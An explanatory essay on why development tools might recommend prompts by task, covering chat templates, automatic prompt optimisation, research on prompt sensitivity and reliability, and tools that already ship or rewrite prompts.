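# Recommending prompts by task: the case for it in machine-learning tools, and what automatic prompt optimisation has achieved

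## What does it mean for a tool to recommend a prompt?

A prompt is the text that a large language model receives before it answers. Companies that build software on these models write most of that text in advance and send it with every request, adding only what the user typed. The wording affects the answers, and most developers find theirs by trial and error. Some development tools now recommend prompts. A tool may supply one prompt for every purpose, offer a different prompt for each kind of task, or run a program that tries many prompts on the developer's examples and keeps the one that scores best. The idea has developed across a patent application, software projects and features that vendors have added to their platforms.

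### What the model receives

Language models, including chat models, continue the sequence of tokens (short chunks of text) they receive. Hugging Face, which publishes a widely used library for running openly available models, explains in *Chat templates* that an application supplies a list of messages, each with a role. The system message, or system prompt, contains instructions for how the model should behave, the user message contains what the person typed, and assistant messages contain the model's earlier replies. A chat template, which comes with the model, then combines the list into one sequence and adds special markers to show where messages begin and end. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are built on the same base model but need different markers, and both would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. If the application leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's reply,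 a model may continue writing the user's message.

Developers rarely touch the markers. They write the system message, which OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* calls the developer message. It compares the developer's message to a function and each user's message to an argument passed to that function. OpenAI suggests four parts for the developer message, usually in this order: the assistant's identity and purpose, instructions, examples, and any background information the model needs. The background goes near the end because it may change from one request to the next.

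The word "prompt" used to have a narrower meaning. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie et al., 2024), a survey of the field and its vocabulary, gives the example "Translate English to French: llama". In 2020, researchers called only "llama" the prompt and the rest a task description. "Prompt" now means the whole string, and the part a tool can usefully recommend is the fixed text that the developer writes.

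That fixed part can convey a task through instructions, demonstrations, or both. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) gives the example of naming capital cities. The instruction is "Given a country, output its capital city", while the prompt built from demonstrations is "Germany: Berlin, Greece: Athens, Japan:", from which the model has to infer the task. Demonstrations convey a format well, but they make every request longer and slower, and Hugging Face's *Prompt engineering* cautions that a model can pick up unintended patterns from them.

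An invented example makes the choices easier to see. A shop wants software to sort each customer message as refund, delivery or account. A second program then passes the message to the right team, and it accepts only a JSON object, a standard machine-readable format with named fields. The developer might begin with a bare prompt, in which {MESSAGE} marks the place for the customer's text:

```
Sort this customer message into refund, delivery or account.
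{MESSAGE}
```

Nothing here mentions JSON, so the model may well reply "Refund" or write a full sentence, and the second program will reject either. Nor does the prompt settle what to do with "It never came, I want my money back", which concerns a delivery and asks for a refund. A fuller prompt deals with both problems:

```
You sort messages sent to an online shop's help desk.

Choose exactly one category:
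- refund: the customer wants money back, for any reason
- delivery: an order is late, lost or damaged, and the
  customer does not ask for money back
- account: sign-in, passwords, addresses, payment details

Return only a JSON object with the single key "category".
Write nothing before or after it.

Examples:
"Where is my parcel?" -> {"category": "delivery"}
"It never came, I want my money back" -> {"category": "refund"}

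Message: {MESSAGE}
```

The instructions to choose exactly one category, return only the object and write nothing around it would suit almost any sorting job. Other lines record decisions that only the shop can make, such as the rule that a lost parcel counts as a refund once the customer asks for money. A tool can supply the general lines without information from the shop, but it needs that information to get the shop's own rules right.

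### Three kinds of recommendation

The simplest recommendation is a default that ships with a model or a library, such as a chat template. Developers do not have to do anything to use it, and may not know it is there. *Templates for Chat Models* describes how older versions of Hugging Face's library used a standard template for each class of model when a model had none of its own. The library could also add a default system prompt, which developers had to switch off if they did not want it. A default template can match the format a model was trained on, which avoids the problems caused by the wrong markers. But a default cannot include instructions for a particular task, such as handling refunds, and a default system prompt has to be vague enough to do no harm in applications its author never saw.

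A tool can do better if it knows the type of task an application does. *What is prompt engineering?*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, lists ten common types, including classification, summarisation, question answering with or without a supplied document, code generation and the extraction of names from text. The categories are loose, and the tenth, "chain-of-thought reasoning", describes a way of answering (step by step) more than a kind of work. Still, the shop's job is plainly classification, and a developer who picks that from a menu, or describes the job in a sentence, gives the tool enough to find or write a suitable prompt. The developer can then expect wording that has worked for other classifiers, with a place for the list of categories and a line about the output format. Without any measurement on the shop's own messages, the recommendation is a well-informed guess,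 and AWS itself advises that the best approach depends on both the task and the data.

The most demanding kind of recommendation comes from a search on the developer's own examples. The developer supplies the application, a set of inputs, usually with the right answers attached, and a target metric, which is the one score the search tries to raise. For the shop that could be the share of messages in the right category. A program then tries out prompts while the model's weights, the numbers that training fixed, stay as they are. Researchers call this prompt optimisation. *SPEAR* (2026), which presents one such optimiser, states the goal for a single prompt as

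$$P^* = \arg\max_{P} \ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g\big(\pi(f(P, x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

In the shop's case, $x_i$ is a customer's message and $y_i$ is the category that staff gave it. The task model $f$, which does the application's work, answers the message under the prompt $P$. A parser $\pi$ extracts the category from the answer, and the metric $g$ compares it with the staff's label. The search looks for the prompt $P^*$ with the highest average score over all $N$ examples. If a malformed answer scores zero because the parser finds no category in it, a prompt can raise the average just by fixing the format, even if the model sorts messages no more accurately.

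Two limits usually apply. The first is a budget, which *Simplicity Goes Far* (2026) counts in rollouts. A rollout is one run of the application on one example with one candidate prompt, so trying ten prompts on 100 messages takes 1,000 rollouts. The second limit, which is optional in *SPEAR*, is a minimum score on an additional "guard" metric. For example, the shop might reject any prompt that produces valid JSON less than 99% of the time, however well it sorts messages.

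New candidates generally come from a language model too. This proposer model starts from a seed prompt, often the developer's own draft, and writes variations. It can be different from the task model. DSPy, an open-source library for building and tuning language-model applications, has a separate setting for each, so a developer can pay for a strong model to write prompts that a cheap one will run.

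Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, built a simple version of the whole loop. They ran a base prompt on a training set, collected the wrong answers, and gave these to the proposer model with the prompt to get revisions. Then they scored the revisions on a validation set, a separate group of examples for choosing among candidates, and kept the best. After at most three rounds, they ran the chosen prompt on a test set of 200 examples that the search had not used. The test set is necessary because the chosen prompt's validation score overstates how well it performs. The search chose that prompt for doing well on the validation examples, and some of any top score is luck.

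When a search ends, the developer knows that the chosen prompt scored higher than the other candidates on the validation set, and a test set adds a fair estimate of how it will do on similar inputs. But a developer can pay for a search and end up with a prompt no better than the original. Across six benchmark datasets, Krazius and colleagues' optimised prompts averaged between 74.0% and 74.25% on the test sets, while the base prompt averaged 74.5% with no search. Stronger optimisers may well do better, since that experiment ran only three rounds of search and used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, both to optimise the prompts and to carry out the tasks.

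According to DSPy's documentation, a typical simple optimisation run costs about $2 and takes about ten minutes. DSPy's optimisers can start from five or ten inputs, in some cases without labels, but for longer runs of one optimiser, the recommendation is at least 200 examples to prevent overfitting, where a prompt suits the particular examples better than the task. Without labels, the shop's metric could check whether each answer is valid JSON, but not whether "refund" was right.

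Some tools can both recommend a prompt from the task description and search for a better one. *Promptomatix* (2025) describes a framework that by default sends the user's draft to a stronger model, which rewrites it in one pass. The framework can also run a search, and it can generate the training examples and pick a metric to fit the type of task, so the developer doesn't have to label any data. For the shop, though, the labels would depend on a model's guess about whether a lost parcel counts as a refund, and the search would favour prompts that agree with that guess.

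### What counts as reliable

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, uses an international standard's definition of reliability: the ability "to perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. By that definition, a reliable application built around a prompt is accurate on new inputs, meets stated requirements such as the output format, and remains stable when the prompt or the model changes. A prompt can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

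Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, exclude accuracy from reliability altogether. They score agents, which are models that act through software tools, on consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and the severity of harm when something goes wrong. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, uses the same four categories on the grounds that average accuracy does not capture them.

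The natural first measure is still accuracy on inputs the developer did not use to choose the prompt. Those inputs should also resemble real use, as NIST asks of any test set. If the shop tests its prompt only on messages from a quiet month, it learns little about how the prompt will perform in the weeks after a sale.

Compliance with requirements should be measured separately. Rabanser and colleagues measure it as the share of tasks in which the agent breaks none of the constraints set in advance. Suppose the shop's prompt picks the right category for 95 messages out of 100 but wraps the JSON object in a friendly sentence in eight of them. A person reading the answers would score the prompt at 95%, but the program that receives them would fail on those eight. Developers can also enforce the format outside the prompt. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documents a feature that constrains the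 model during generation so that the answer fits a JSON schema the developer supplies. The exceptions Anthropic lists are refusals, answers that hit the length limit, and labels whose capitals may change, such as "Payment problem" becoming "Payment Problem". The feature also adds a system prompt to explain the format, which makes it another shipped default. It does not guarantee that the model chooses the right label, so a correctly formatted answer can still send a customer to the wrong team.

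Stability concerns how results change when part of the setup changes, such as the wording of the instructions. Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's accuracy on reworded instructions by its accuracy on the originals and cap the result at 1, so a fall from 90% to 81% gives 0.9. When a developer replaces one prompt with another, the totals can also hide many individual changes. If the shop's accuracy rises from 90 messages in 100 to 92, the new prompt may have fixed two and broken none, or fixed eight and broken six. Those six are regressions, examples that the old prompt got right and the new one gets wrong. Churn counts changes in both directions, so in the second case it is 14.

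The model may also change while the prompt stays the same. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested prompts for grading how well a passage answers a search query on successive versions of the same model families. With one prompt, exact agreement with human graders on a 2019 dataset fell from 55.8% under GPT-4o Mini to 35.6% under GPT-5 Mini. With a second prompt, which works through a list of questions about the passage, the same switch raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%. Whether the newer model did better therefore depended on the prompt. Regressions occurred even where overall agreement improved. Under the first prompt, Llama 3.1 agreed with the graders far more often than Llama 3 did, but the switch still had a regression rate of 6.7%.

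Developers cannot avoid such switches for long. OpenAI advises them to pin an application to one dated version of a model and to build tests for upgrades, but according to *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for businesses, providers retire hosted versions within 12 to 18 months of general release. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software firm Tursio spent a couple of months moving its prompts to a new model version for the first time, and a couple of weeks once it had a set procedure with repeatable tests. A recommended prompt therefore needs a record of the model version it was tested on, and a new test when that version is retired.

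## Why not leave the prompt to each developer?

Developers know their own applications better than any toolmaker does. The case for recommending prompts therefore has to show that developers who work alone miss something. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The wording of a prompt changes how well an application works.
2. Developers cannot easily see how much it changes.
3. The companies that make the models, and people who have built similar applications, know things about prompts that a newcomer does not.
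4. A tool that passes this knowledge on will prevent failures that developers would otherwise ship, or would have to discover for themselves.

### How much the wording matters

In the best-known demonstration, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts (separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options) and kept the instructions and examples fixed. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten plausible formats at random and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, on the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, was 76. On a task that involves sorting passages by type of stereotype, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy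 from 4.3% to 82.6%. Large gaps remained with larger models, extra examples and instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions). With 320 formats per task, GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points.

There was also little pattern for a developer to learn. Sclar and colleagues made two small formatting changes in a row and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about a third of cases, as expected by chance.

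Some of this apparent sensitivity comes from the way researchers score answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and scored the answers in two ways. The first used the usual automatic methods, which compare the probabilities a model assigns to each option or extract the answer by a fixed rule. The second used another language model to judge whether the answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under automatic scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a model as judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point. On a mathematics benchmark whose automatic scorer recognises equivalent expressions, accuracy varied little under either method.

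Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation, which is persuasive for benchmark averages but less so for individual answers. Their human annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompt templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all correct or all incorrect. For the other 27%, whether the model answered correctly depended on the template, and the gains and losses largely cancelled out in the average.

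Strict scoring is also sometimes realistic. For example, the shop's second program will reject a bare "Refund" even though a judge would easily understand it. But such programs don't compare the probabilities of answer options, so a developer should not expect swings as large as Gemma's. Sclar and colleagues' main figures are also based on probabilities, although they found even larger gaps when they matched the text of the answers.

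Researchers at the Wharton School also found that rewording a prompt can change a model's answers to individual questions while its average score stays steady. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 198 PhD-level science questions, 100 times each under every prompt. Whether the prompt began with "Please" or "I order you" made no reliable difference to GPT-4o's overall results, but on single questions it changed the share of correct answers by as much as 61 percentage points in one direction and 63 in the other. Those are the extremes among 198 questions, but they are far too large to be due to chance.

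One instruction, on how to format the answer, did help overall. Without it, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right on all 100 runs fell by 8.6 percentage points, and GPT-4o-mini's share fell by 12.1. The share they got right on most runs did not reliably fall for either model. The instruction seems to have made the models more consistent but not more knowledgeable.

Newer models are still sensitive to how a prompt is written, though to varying degrees. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the text of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the meaning and tested eight models, including two commercial ones from the second half of 2025. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy three of them lost.

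| Change to the text | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split words, odd spacing | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra characters at the start or end | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Each figure is for the most damaging change of its kind on each benchmark, averaged over the six, so a typical change does less harm. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, which probably held it back. The changes that harm the commercial models most are ones that users make, and a recommended prompt can't stop the shop's customers from misspelling "parcel". Paraphrase is closer to what a developer controls, and the two commercial models differ sharply in how much it affects them.

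The nearest test for the strongest models of late 2026 comes from Google. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including Gemini 4 Carbon, on 136 families of easy tasks. Each family has four close versions that rename things, reorder clauses or change a picture's layout. Sixteen of the models came out after the researchers finished writing the tasks in July 2026. The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but the probability of getting all four versions right four times each averaged only 85.8%. If every attempt had carried an independent 3% risk of failure, that figure would have been about 61%, so the errors must cluster on particular prompts.

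This is evidence that some inconsistency remains, but it does not isolate the effect of wording. Kelly and colleagues kept only versions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, the correct answer differs between some versions, and 73% of the errors involved visual perception.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. It tested which of two things models choose to protect first, such as a dog in a raincoat or an unframed watercolour. Paraphrasing 262 prompts produced no statistically reliable shift in the choices of four models. This result is also an average, so choices could still have changed on single prompts. None of these experiments measures how much a developer's choice between equivalent instructions matters on the strongest models of late 2026.

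### What a developer can find out alone

For *PromptMaker* (2022), Jiang, Olson and colleagues interviewed eleven Google designers, engineers and other staff who were building prototypes with a model similar to GPT-3. One participant, who wanted example sentences for vocabulary words, got good results from a prompt that began "The sentence that uses the word" but not from "Use the word ... in a sentence". The model's output varied from run to run, so participants could not tell whether an edit had helped or they had been lucky. They judged results by eye and picked up tips by word of mouth, such as adding "tldr:" to get a summary.

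Current models handle plain requests far better than earlier ones, but it is still hard to tell whether a change to a prompt helps. In Meincke and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o answered only about 30% of the questions correctly on all 100 runs, and a little under half correctly on most runs. So a developer who compares two prompts by running each once on a handful of inputs may well prefer the worse one.

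Developers can test the effect of wording themselves. The shop could label a few hundred old messages and compare prompts on those, but many people never do this. *PEDAL* (2026), a proposal for an archive of tested prompts, cites earlier research in which users tested their prompts opportunistically rather than systematically. *POSIX* (2024), which proposes an index of prompt sensitivity, noted that the documents in which vendors announced widely used models often contained no analysis of that sensitivity either.

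*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models can write variations of a prompt but cannot predict which will work best, so asking a model for advice cannot replace testing. This weakens the case for tools that rewrite a developer's draft once without testing the result.

### What model makers and earlier users know

Some useful knowledge about prompts is hard to guess. For example, a developer can't work out the markers in a chat template from the model's answers. A newcomer can also misjudge the effect of demonstrations. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) gave 29 openly available models five arithmetic problems with only their final answers before asking a new one. Accuracy fell by 5.7 points on average, although most people would expect the examples to help.

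The demonstrations had taught the models to answer briefly. The models wrote long answers, often with their working, to 44% of the questions without the demonstrations and 4% with them, even though the prompt asked for only the answer. When the researchers cut every answer off after a few words, so that no model could reason in writing, the same demonstrations raised accuracy by 2.9 points. Anyone who knows this can add working to the demonstrations or omit the demonstrations.

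Earlier users can also pass on techniques that work. One of Jiang and colleagues' participants found that labelling each part of an example "Place:" or "Description:" made the output more dependable, and teammates reused the layout for their own characters. But much shared advice is untested. According to *PEDAL*, the sites where people exchange prompts treat them as interchangeable snippets, with no evidence of how each one performed. People are often advised to be polite to the model, but Meincke and colleagues found that this had no consistent benefit. A tool that collects such tips without testing them will spread bad ones along with good ones.

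The larger difficulty is that knowledge about one model may not apply to another. Sclar and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the prompt formats that suited different models. In *Optimization before Evaluation* (2025), Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues at the software company SAP and Stanford University examined how this affects the choice of a model. They ranked five models under a shared prompt, optimised the prompt separately for each model, and ranked them again. The models all date from 2024, and the paper does not name them.

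Three of the eight datasets were public benchmarks. The other five came from SAP's own business and included requests to a digital assistant, data from delivery notes and questions about products. GPT-4o proposed revisions to the prompts, and a revision was kept only if it scored higher on validation examples.

The ranking of the models changed a great deal after optimisation. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other, averaged 0.23 between the rankings before and after. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Model B led under the shared prompt with 85.0%. After optimisation, Model D, the smallest of the five, led with 93.0%, up from 81.3%. On the delivery notes, Model B rose from 24.6% to 73.1%. The ranking barely changed on the assistant's requests, which the models only had to sort into three categories.

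These results should be treated with some caution. Several test sets were small (one had 61 examples), the researchers did not repeat the optimisation, and some models started within a point or two of each other, so their ranking could change by chance. One dataset's test examples included those used for optimisation, and the table of scores appears to repeat GSM8K's optimised results under another benchmark. Without these two datasets, the average tau is 0.25, so the main finding does not depend on them.

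Part of the improvement also came from formatting. In one example, Model D correctly worked out that a man had 91 trees left "after 10 years", but the scorer, which takes the last number in the answer, recorded 10. The optimised prompt told the model to put the final answer prominently at the end. A better parser would have fixed the error without changing the prompt.

Even so, a developer who compares several models using a single prompt may pick the wrong model. The experiment supports recommending prompts for a particular model rather than the same prompt for all of them, although Sadjoli and colleagues did not test whether a prompt optimised for one model would help another. Optimisation did not always raise scores. Model C's score on consultancy questions fell from 68.2% to 64.9%.

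*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a tool can pass on useful knowledge. The researchers wrote ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions and ran them all on one model, Alibaba's Qwen-plus. Prompts that scored well under every variant tended to contain specialist terms and explicit directions, such as "validate function parameters" rather than "check the inputs". The researchers then built a program that adds such wording automatically. In code generation, it cut the variance of the scores by 40.7% without lowering the average. Another language model did the scoring, so the result partly reflects that model's biases.

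A tool does not have to find the best possible prompt to be useful. Sclar and colleagues, despite the variation they measured, consider it reasonable for someone building an application to settle on one format that works well enough. The argument for recommending prompts requires only that the suggested prompt is usually better than a newcomer's first attempt. This still has to be tested on the model in question, because Krazius and colleagues' simple search ended with prompts no better than the ones it began with.

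### The case against recommending

Sceptics can point out that stronger models need less help, and there is some evidence for this. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested five prompting techniques on successive versions of three model families. The newer GPT model, GPT-4o, gained little from structured prompts and sometimes did worse with them, but Qwen2.5, a small open model, still benefited substantially from demonstrations. Both models date from 2024.

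Ariel and colleagues' results suggest why prompts to reason step by step become unnecessary. On competition mathematics, asking Qwen4-Max to reason step by step raised its accuracy by only 2.7 points over asking for the answer alone. But the model still wrote at length on 79% of the questions when asked for the answer alone. When the researchers prevented this by starting the answer for it and cutting it off a few words later, the advantage of reasoning was 16.0 points. Reasoning still helped, but the model usually did it without being prompted. The current flagship models of three leading developers reason by default and do not let users switch this off.

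The sceptics are right about advice on how to think, and a tool that still adds "think step by step" to every prompt is out of date. But models still need instructions that carry information, because no model, however capable, can deduce the shop's own rule about lost parcels. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, finds that later systems depend less on carefully crafted examples but may still be sensitive to phrasing, the requested output format, unstated standards of judgement and the available tools. A good recommendation for such a model would lead the developer to specify the format, standards and tools.

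A more serious worry is that a ready-made prompt hides a choice the developer should make. A general classification prompt might tell the model to pick the category a message is mainly about. "It never came, I want my money back" could then go to the delivery team, although nobody at the shop had decided that it should. Rewording a prompt to make it more stable can also hide a choice. Xie and colleagues' program turns "fix the code" into an instruction to debug it "based on syntax standards", which is more precise but doesn't help someone whose program runs without errors but prints the wrong total.

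Schulhoff and colleagues argue that whoever writes the prompt should work with domain experts, who know what the system should do and why. In their case study, automated search combined with human revision did better than either alone. A tool can support this combination by showing developers the prompt it recommends and marking gaps for their own rules. Writing the prompt from scratch doesn't guarantee that it will include those rules, since the shop's bare first draft also left the handling of lost parcels to the model. The worry is a strong reason not to insert prompts where developers will never see them, but a much weaker reason not to offer a draft that they read and edit.

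The last objection is that thousands of applications sharing a prompt may also share its mistakes. In a master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tested many wordings of the same tasks on four models. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between wording and example, and a single wording was rarely the best or the worst throughout. Different prompts therefore tend to fail on different inputs. If every shop sorts complaints with the same prompt and model, an awkwardly phrased complaint may go to the wrong team at all of them, whereas if each shop wrote its own prompt, some would get it right. This matters most where people rely on a second chance, as when a job applicant rejected by one company's software applies to another company.

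When one shop's prompt fails, however, its customers aren't helped by other shops' prompts that would have worked, so a more accurate shared prompt may be worth the loss of variety. A tool could also recommend several wordings and combine their answers. Sadrieh describes existing methods that do this to reduce the influence of any one phrasing, though they must run the model once for each wording. A shared fault is also easier to notice, and its correction can reach every application at once. A bad correction can spread the same way, so developers would still need to test a revised prompt on their own examples before accepting it.

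## Which tools already supply prompts by task?

Much of the proposal already exists in some form. Some model makers store a short prompt for each task in the model's files. Other projects publish collections of longer templates, and Amazon and Anthropic offer services that rewrite a developer's draft. The stored prompts have the clearest evidence, because the makers trained their models on the same words. The rewriting services change far more of the prompt, but there is little published evidence for them.

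### Prompts stored with the model

An early example is T5, a language model that Google released in 2019. Hugging Face hosts a configuration file for it with a separate entry for each task. The entry for summarisation contains the prefix "summarize: ", a summary length of 30 to 200 tokens and a few other settings. Three more entries cover translation from English into German, French and Romanian. The developer's program puts the prefix in front of the text. According to Hugging Face's documentation, this helps because Google used the same prefix in training. The model has already learned to associate that wording with the task, so developers have little reason to look for a better one.

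Makers of text-embedding models also supply prompts by task. These models turn each text into a list of numbers, which a program can compare to find similar texts. A search program matches short questions to long passages, while a sorting program compares texts of the same kind, and a short prompt in front of each text indicates the task. Sentence Transformers' *Training with Prompts*, part of the documentation for a popular library, advises model makers to save these prompts in a configuration file under names such as "query" and "document". The developer passes the name and the library adds the words. According to Sentence Transformers' *Computing Embeddings*, a model maker can also set a default prompt, which the library uses unless the developer chooses another.

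The measured gains are modest. Sentence Transformers cites research behind the embedding model INSTRUCTOR, where adding instructions improved results by about 6% on average. For retrieval, or finding relevant documents, the improvement was 0.4% with a small model and 2.7% with a large one. In Sentence Transformers' own experiment, two models trained and run with prompts scored 0.66% and 0.90% higher on retrieval than the same models without them. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reports gains of 1% to 5% on most tasks for its Qwen3 embedding models.

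Developers miss even these gains if they never find the prompt. On Hugging Face's site, a user named jdwh08s pointed out in *Add query prompt to Sentence Transformers Config?* that the configuration file for a Mixedbread model lacked the company's recommended search prompt, which was "a bit easy to miss". Mixedbread replied that it had published the model before the option to include one existed, and it later merged jdwh08s's fix, *Build in query prompt to Sentence Transformers Config*. Another user, Tonic, raised a similar problem with an Alibaba model in *config_sentence_transformers.json does not include the prompt to embeddings mappings*. That model's configuration file had one general search prompt, and the prompts for other tasks were in a benchmarking script.

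Even a developer who finds the list can choose the wrong prompt. Google's *Generating Embeddings with EmbeddingGemma 2 and Sentence Transformers* shows 20 named prompts for a recent embedding model, with only eight distinct texts among them. For its customer messages, the shop would naturally pick "Classification". Google advises against this for a company's own labels, such as "Billing Issue" or "Sales Inquiry", because the training data did not include them. It recommends "Clustering" instead and reserves "Classification" for common sets of labels such as positive, neutral and negative. Google gives no scores for the two prompts on custom labels. A newcomer would be unlikely to guess this advice, and a tool that matched the shop's job to a task name would choose the prompt Google advises against.

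Chat models can have stored prompts too. Alibaba Cloud's *数学能力(Qwen-Math)*, a guide to the company's mathematics models, gives the default system message that the service adds automatically: "Please reason step by step, and put your final answer within `\boxed{}`." `\boxed{}` is typesetting code that draws a box around the answer.

Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, measured how much such wording matters. They gave four general-purpose Qwen3 models the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, with extended reasoning switched off. They told the models to box the answer in one condition, told them to begin the last line with "Answer:" in another, and gave no instruction in a third. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

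| Model size (parameters) | Boxed answer | No instruction | "Answer:" line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 81.0 | 78.9 | 39.1 |
| 8 billion | 80.5 | 78.7 | 60.4 |
| 14 billion | 83.3 | 82.3 | 52.9 |
| 32 billion | 82.4 | 80.8 | 52.8 |

The expected wording added at most about two points, because the models tend to box their answers anyway. The rival format lowered scores by 20 to 42 points. Some of that loss came from the scoring program, which looked for "Answer:" and missed correct answers in boxes. This happened in 18.1% of the smallest model's attempts across MATH-500 and two harder benchmarks, but only 2.7% of the largest model's. Sang and colleagues think the unfamiliar instruction also harmed the models' reasoning. They may be right, but the "Answer:" scorer required an exact match while the other accepted equivalent expressions, so the experiment cannot separate harm to reasoning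 from differences in scoring. A tool that supplied the stored prompt would mainly protect developers from choosing a bad format.

### Shared templates and workbenches

Hugging Face's site has separate repositories for models, datasets and hosted applications. In *Prompts on the HF Hub* (2024), Moritz Laurer complains that prompts for a model's special abilities appear unsystematically in model cards, the pages that describe each model, or that users have to find them on GitHub or in the appendices of papers. Laurer proposes a standard place for these prompts, in YAML files (a plain-text format for structured data) beside the model's weights, and wrote a Python library, hf_hub_prompts, to go with the proposal.

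Laurer's main example is InternVL2, a model that handles images as well as text. Its makers trained it to locate objects when given the request "Please provide the bounding box coordinate of the region this sentence describes", followed by a description of the object between special markers. The library downloads this template, inserts "the bird" as the description and combines it with the picture. The model returns four numbers, 54, 402, 515 and 933, which define a rectangle around the bird. A developer who just asked where the bird was would have no reason to expect an answer in that form.

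The same kind of file could accompany a dataset. FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages, was built using a Llama 3 model to score web texts for educational value, and the scoring prompt is published as a plain text file. A YAML file could also record the model and its settings, which would help others reproduce the scores. Prompts that work with many models could have their own repositories.

Under this scheme, the developer still has to find the right file and call the library. The examples are in Laurer's own repositories, so they show how the format works but not that model makers have adopted it. The proposal includes no measurements. Its most likely benefit is saving developers time and preventing mistakes in copying prompts.

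PromptSource, an earlier project, organises prompt templates by dataset. Volunteers connected with BigScience, an international research collaboration, wrote prompts for standard datasets in a shared template language. *Interactive and Visual Prompt Engineering for Ad-hoc Task Adaptation* (Strobelt, Webson and colleagues, 2022) describes PromptIDE, a workbench that offers these templates as starting points and tests them on data.

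A PromptIDE user first loads a standard dataset or a file of their own. They then write a template with up to three variable parts. The program runs every combination on up to 20 examples and lists the best-scoring versions first. The user edits a promising version and tests it on a larger sample, such as 100 examples. The results show which labels the model confuses and which other words it would have been more likely to use. Finally, the user exports the prompt as a file that other software can run.

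In one of Strobelt and colleagues' cases, a model sorting news stories by topic often confused the label "Technology" with others. The results showed that "Science" was a more natural word, and performance rose substantially when they changed the label. In another case, with reading-comprehension questions, "Choose between A, B, C, and D:" consistently did worse than "Possible answers:" or no introduction. The model was small by today's standards, so these wordings may not matter now. But PromptIDE also tests a borrowed template on the user's own examples, which a plain library of templates does not do.

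Amazon's templates come without any such test. AWS's *Prompt templates and examples for Amazon Bedrock text models* covers ten types of task on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several companies. The classification template for Amazon's Titan model has a text, a question and a list of choices. The version for Anthropic's Claude puts the text inside XML tags, which mark where it begins and ends. Developers copy the template and fill in the gaps.

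Each template has a sample output but no score. AWS says that "model encouragement" can help with questions, and offers a prompt that praises the model and says that correct answers make it happy. AWS gives one sample answer to this prompt, but none to the same prompt without the praise for comparison. Meincke and colleagues' results on polite wording suggest that developers should test such advice before relying on it.

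Mozilla.ai's *Prompt & Content Catalog* documents more carefully where its prompts come from. Mozilla.ai, an AI company that Mozilla founded, maintains a library of guardrails, models that check whether a text breaks a policy or meets a standard. For each guardrail, the catalogue gives a default prompt, usually with a link to its source, and labels it "author" if it is the original wording or "adapted" if Mozilla.ai has changed it. Developers can override the defaults.

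The labels are useful because small changes are easy to overlook. The original prompt for GLIDER, a model that grades text, contains the phrase "Your output must in the following format". Mozilla.ai's version adds the missing "be". The original full prompt for DynaGuard, which checks a conversation against a list of rules, leaves room for reasoning in the output, while the adapted default leaves room only for PASS or FAIL. Adding "be" is probably harmless, but leaving no room for reasoning could affect accuracy. The catalogue has no scores for either change, but developers can see that the wording differs and compare the versions.

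### One-click rewriting

The rewriting services start from the developer's own prompt. Amazon introduced its version in November 2024 and, according to AWS's *Prompt Optimization in Amazon Bedrock now generally available* (2025), opened it to all customers the following April. The developer writes a prompt, selects the model that will run it and presses "Optimize". Bedrock shows a rewritten prompt beside the original, and the developer decides which to keep.

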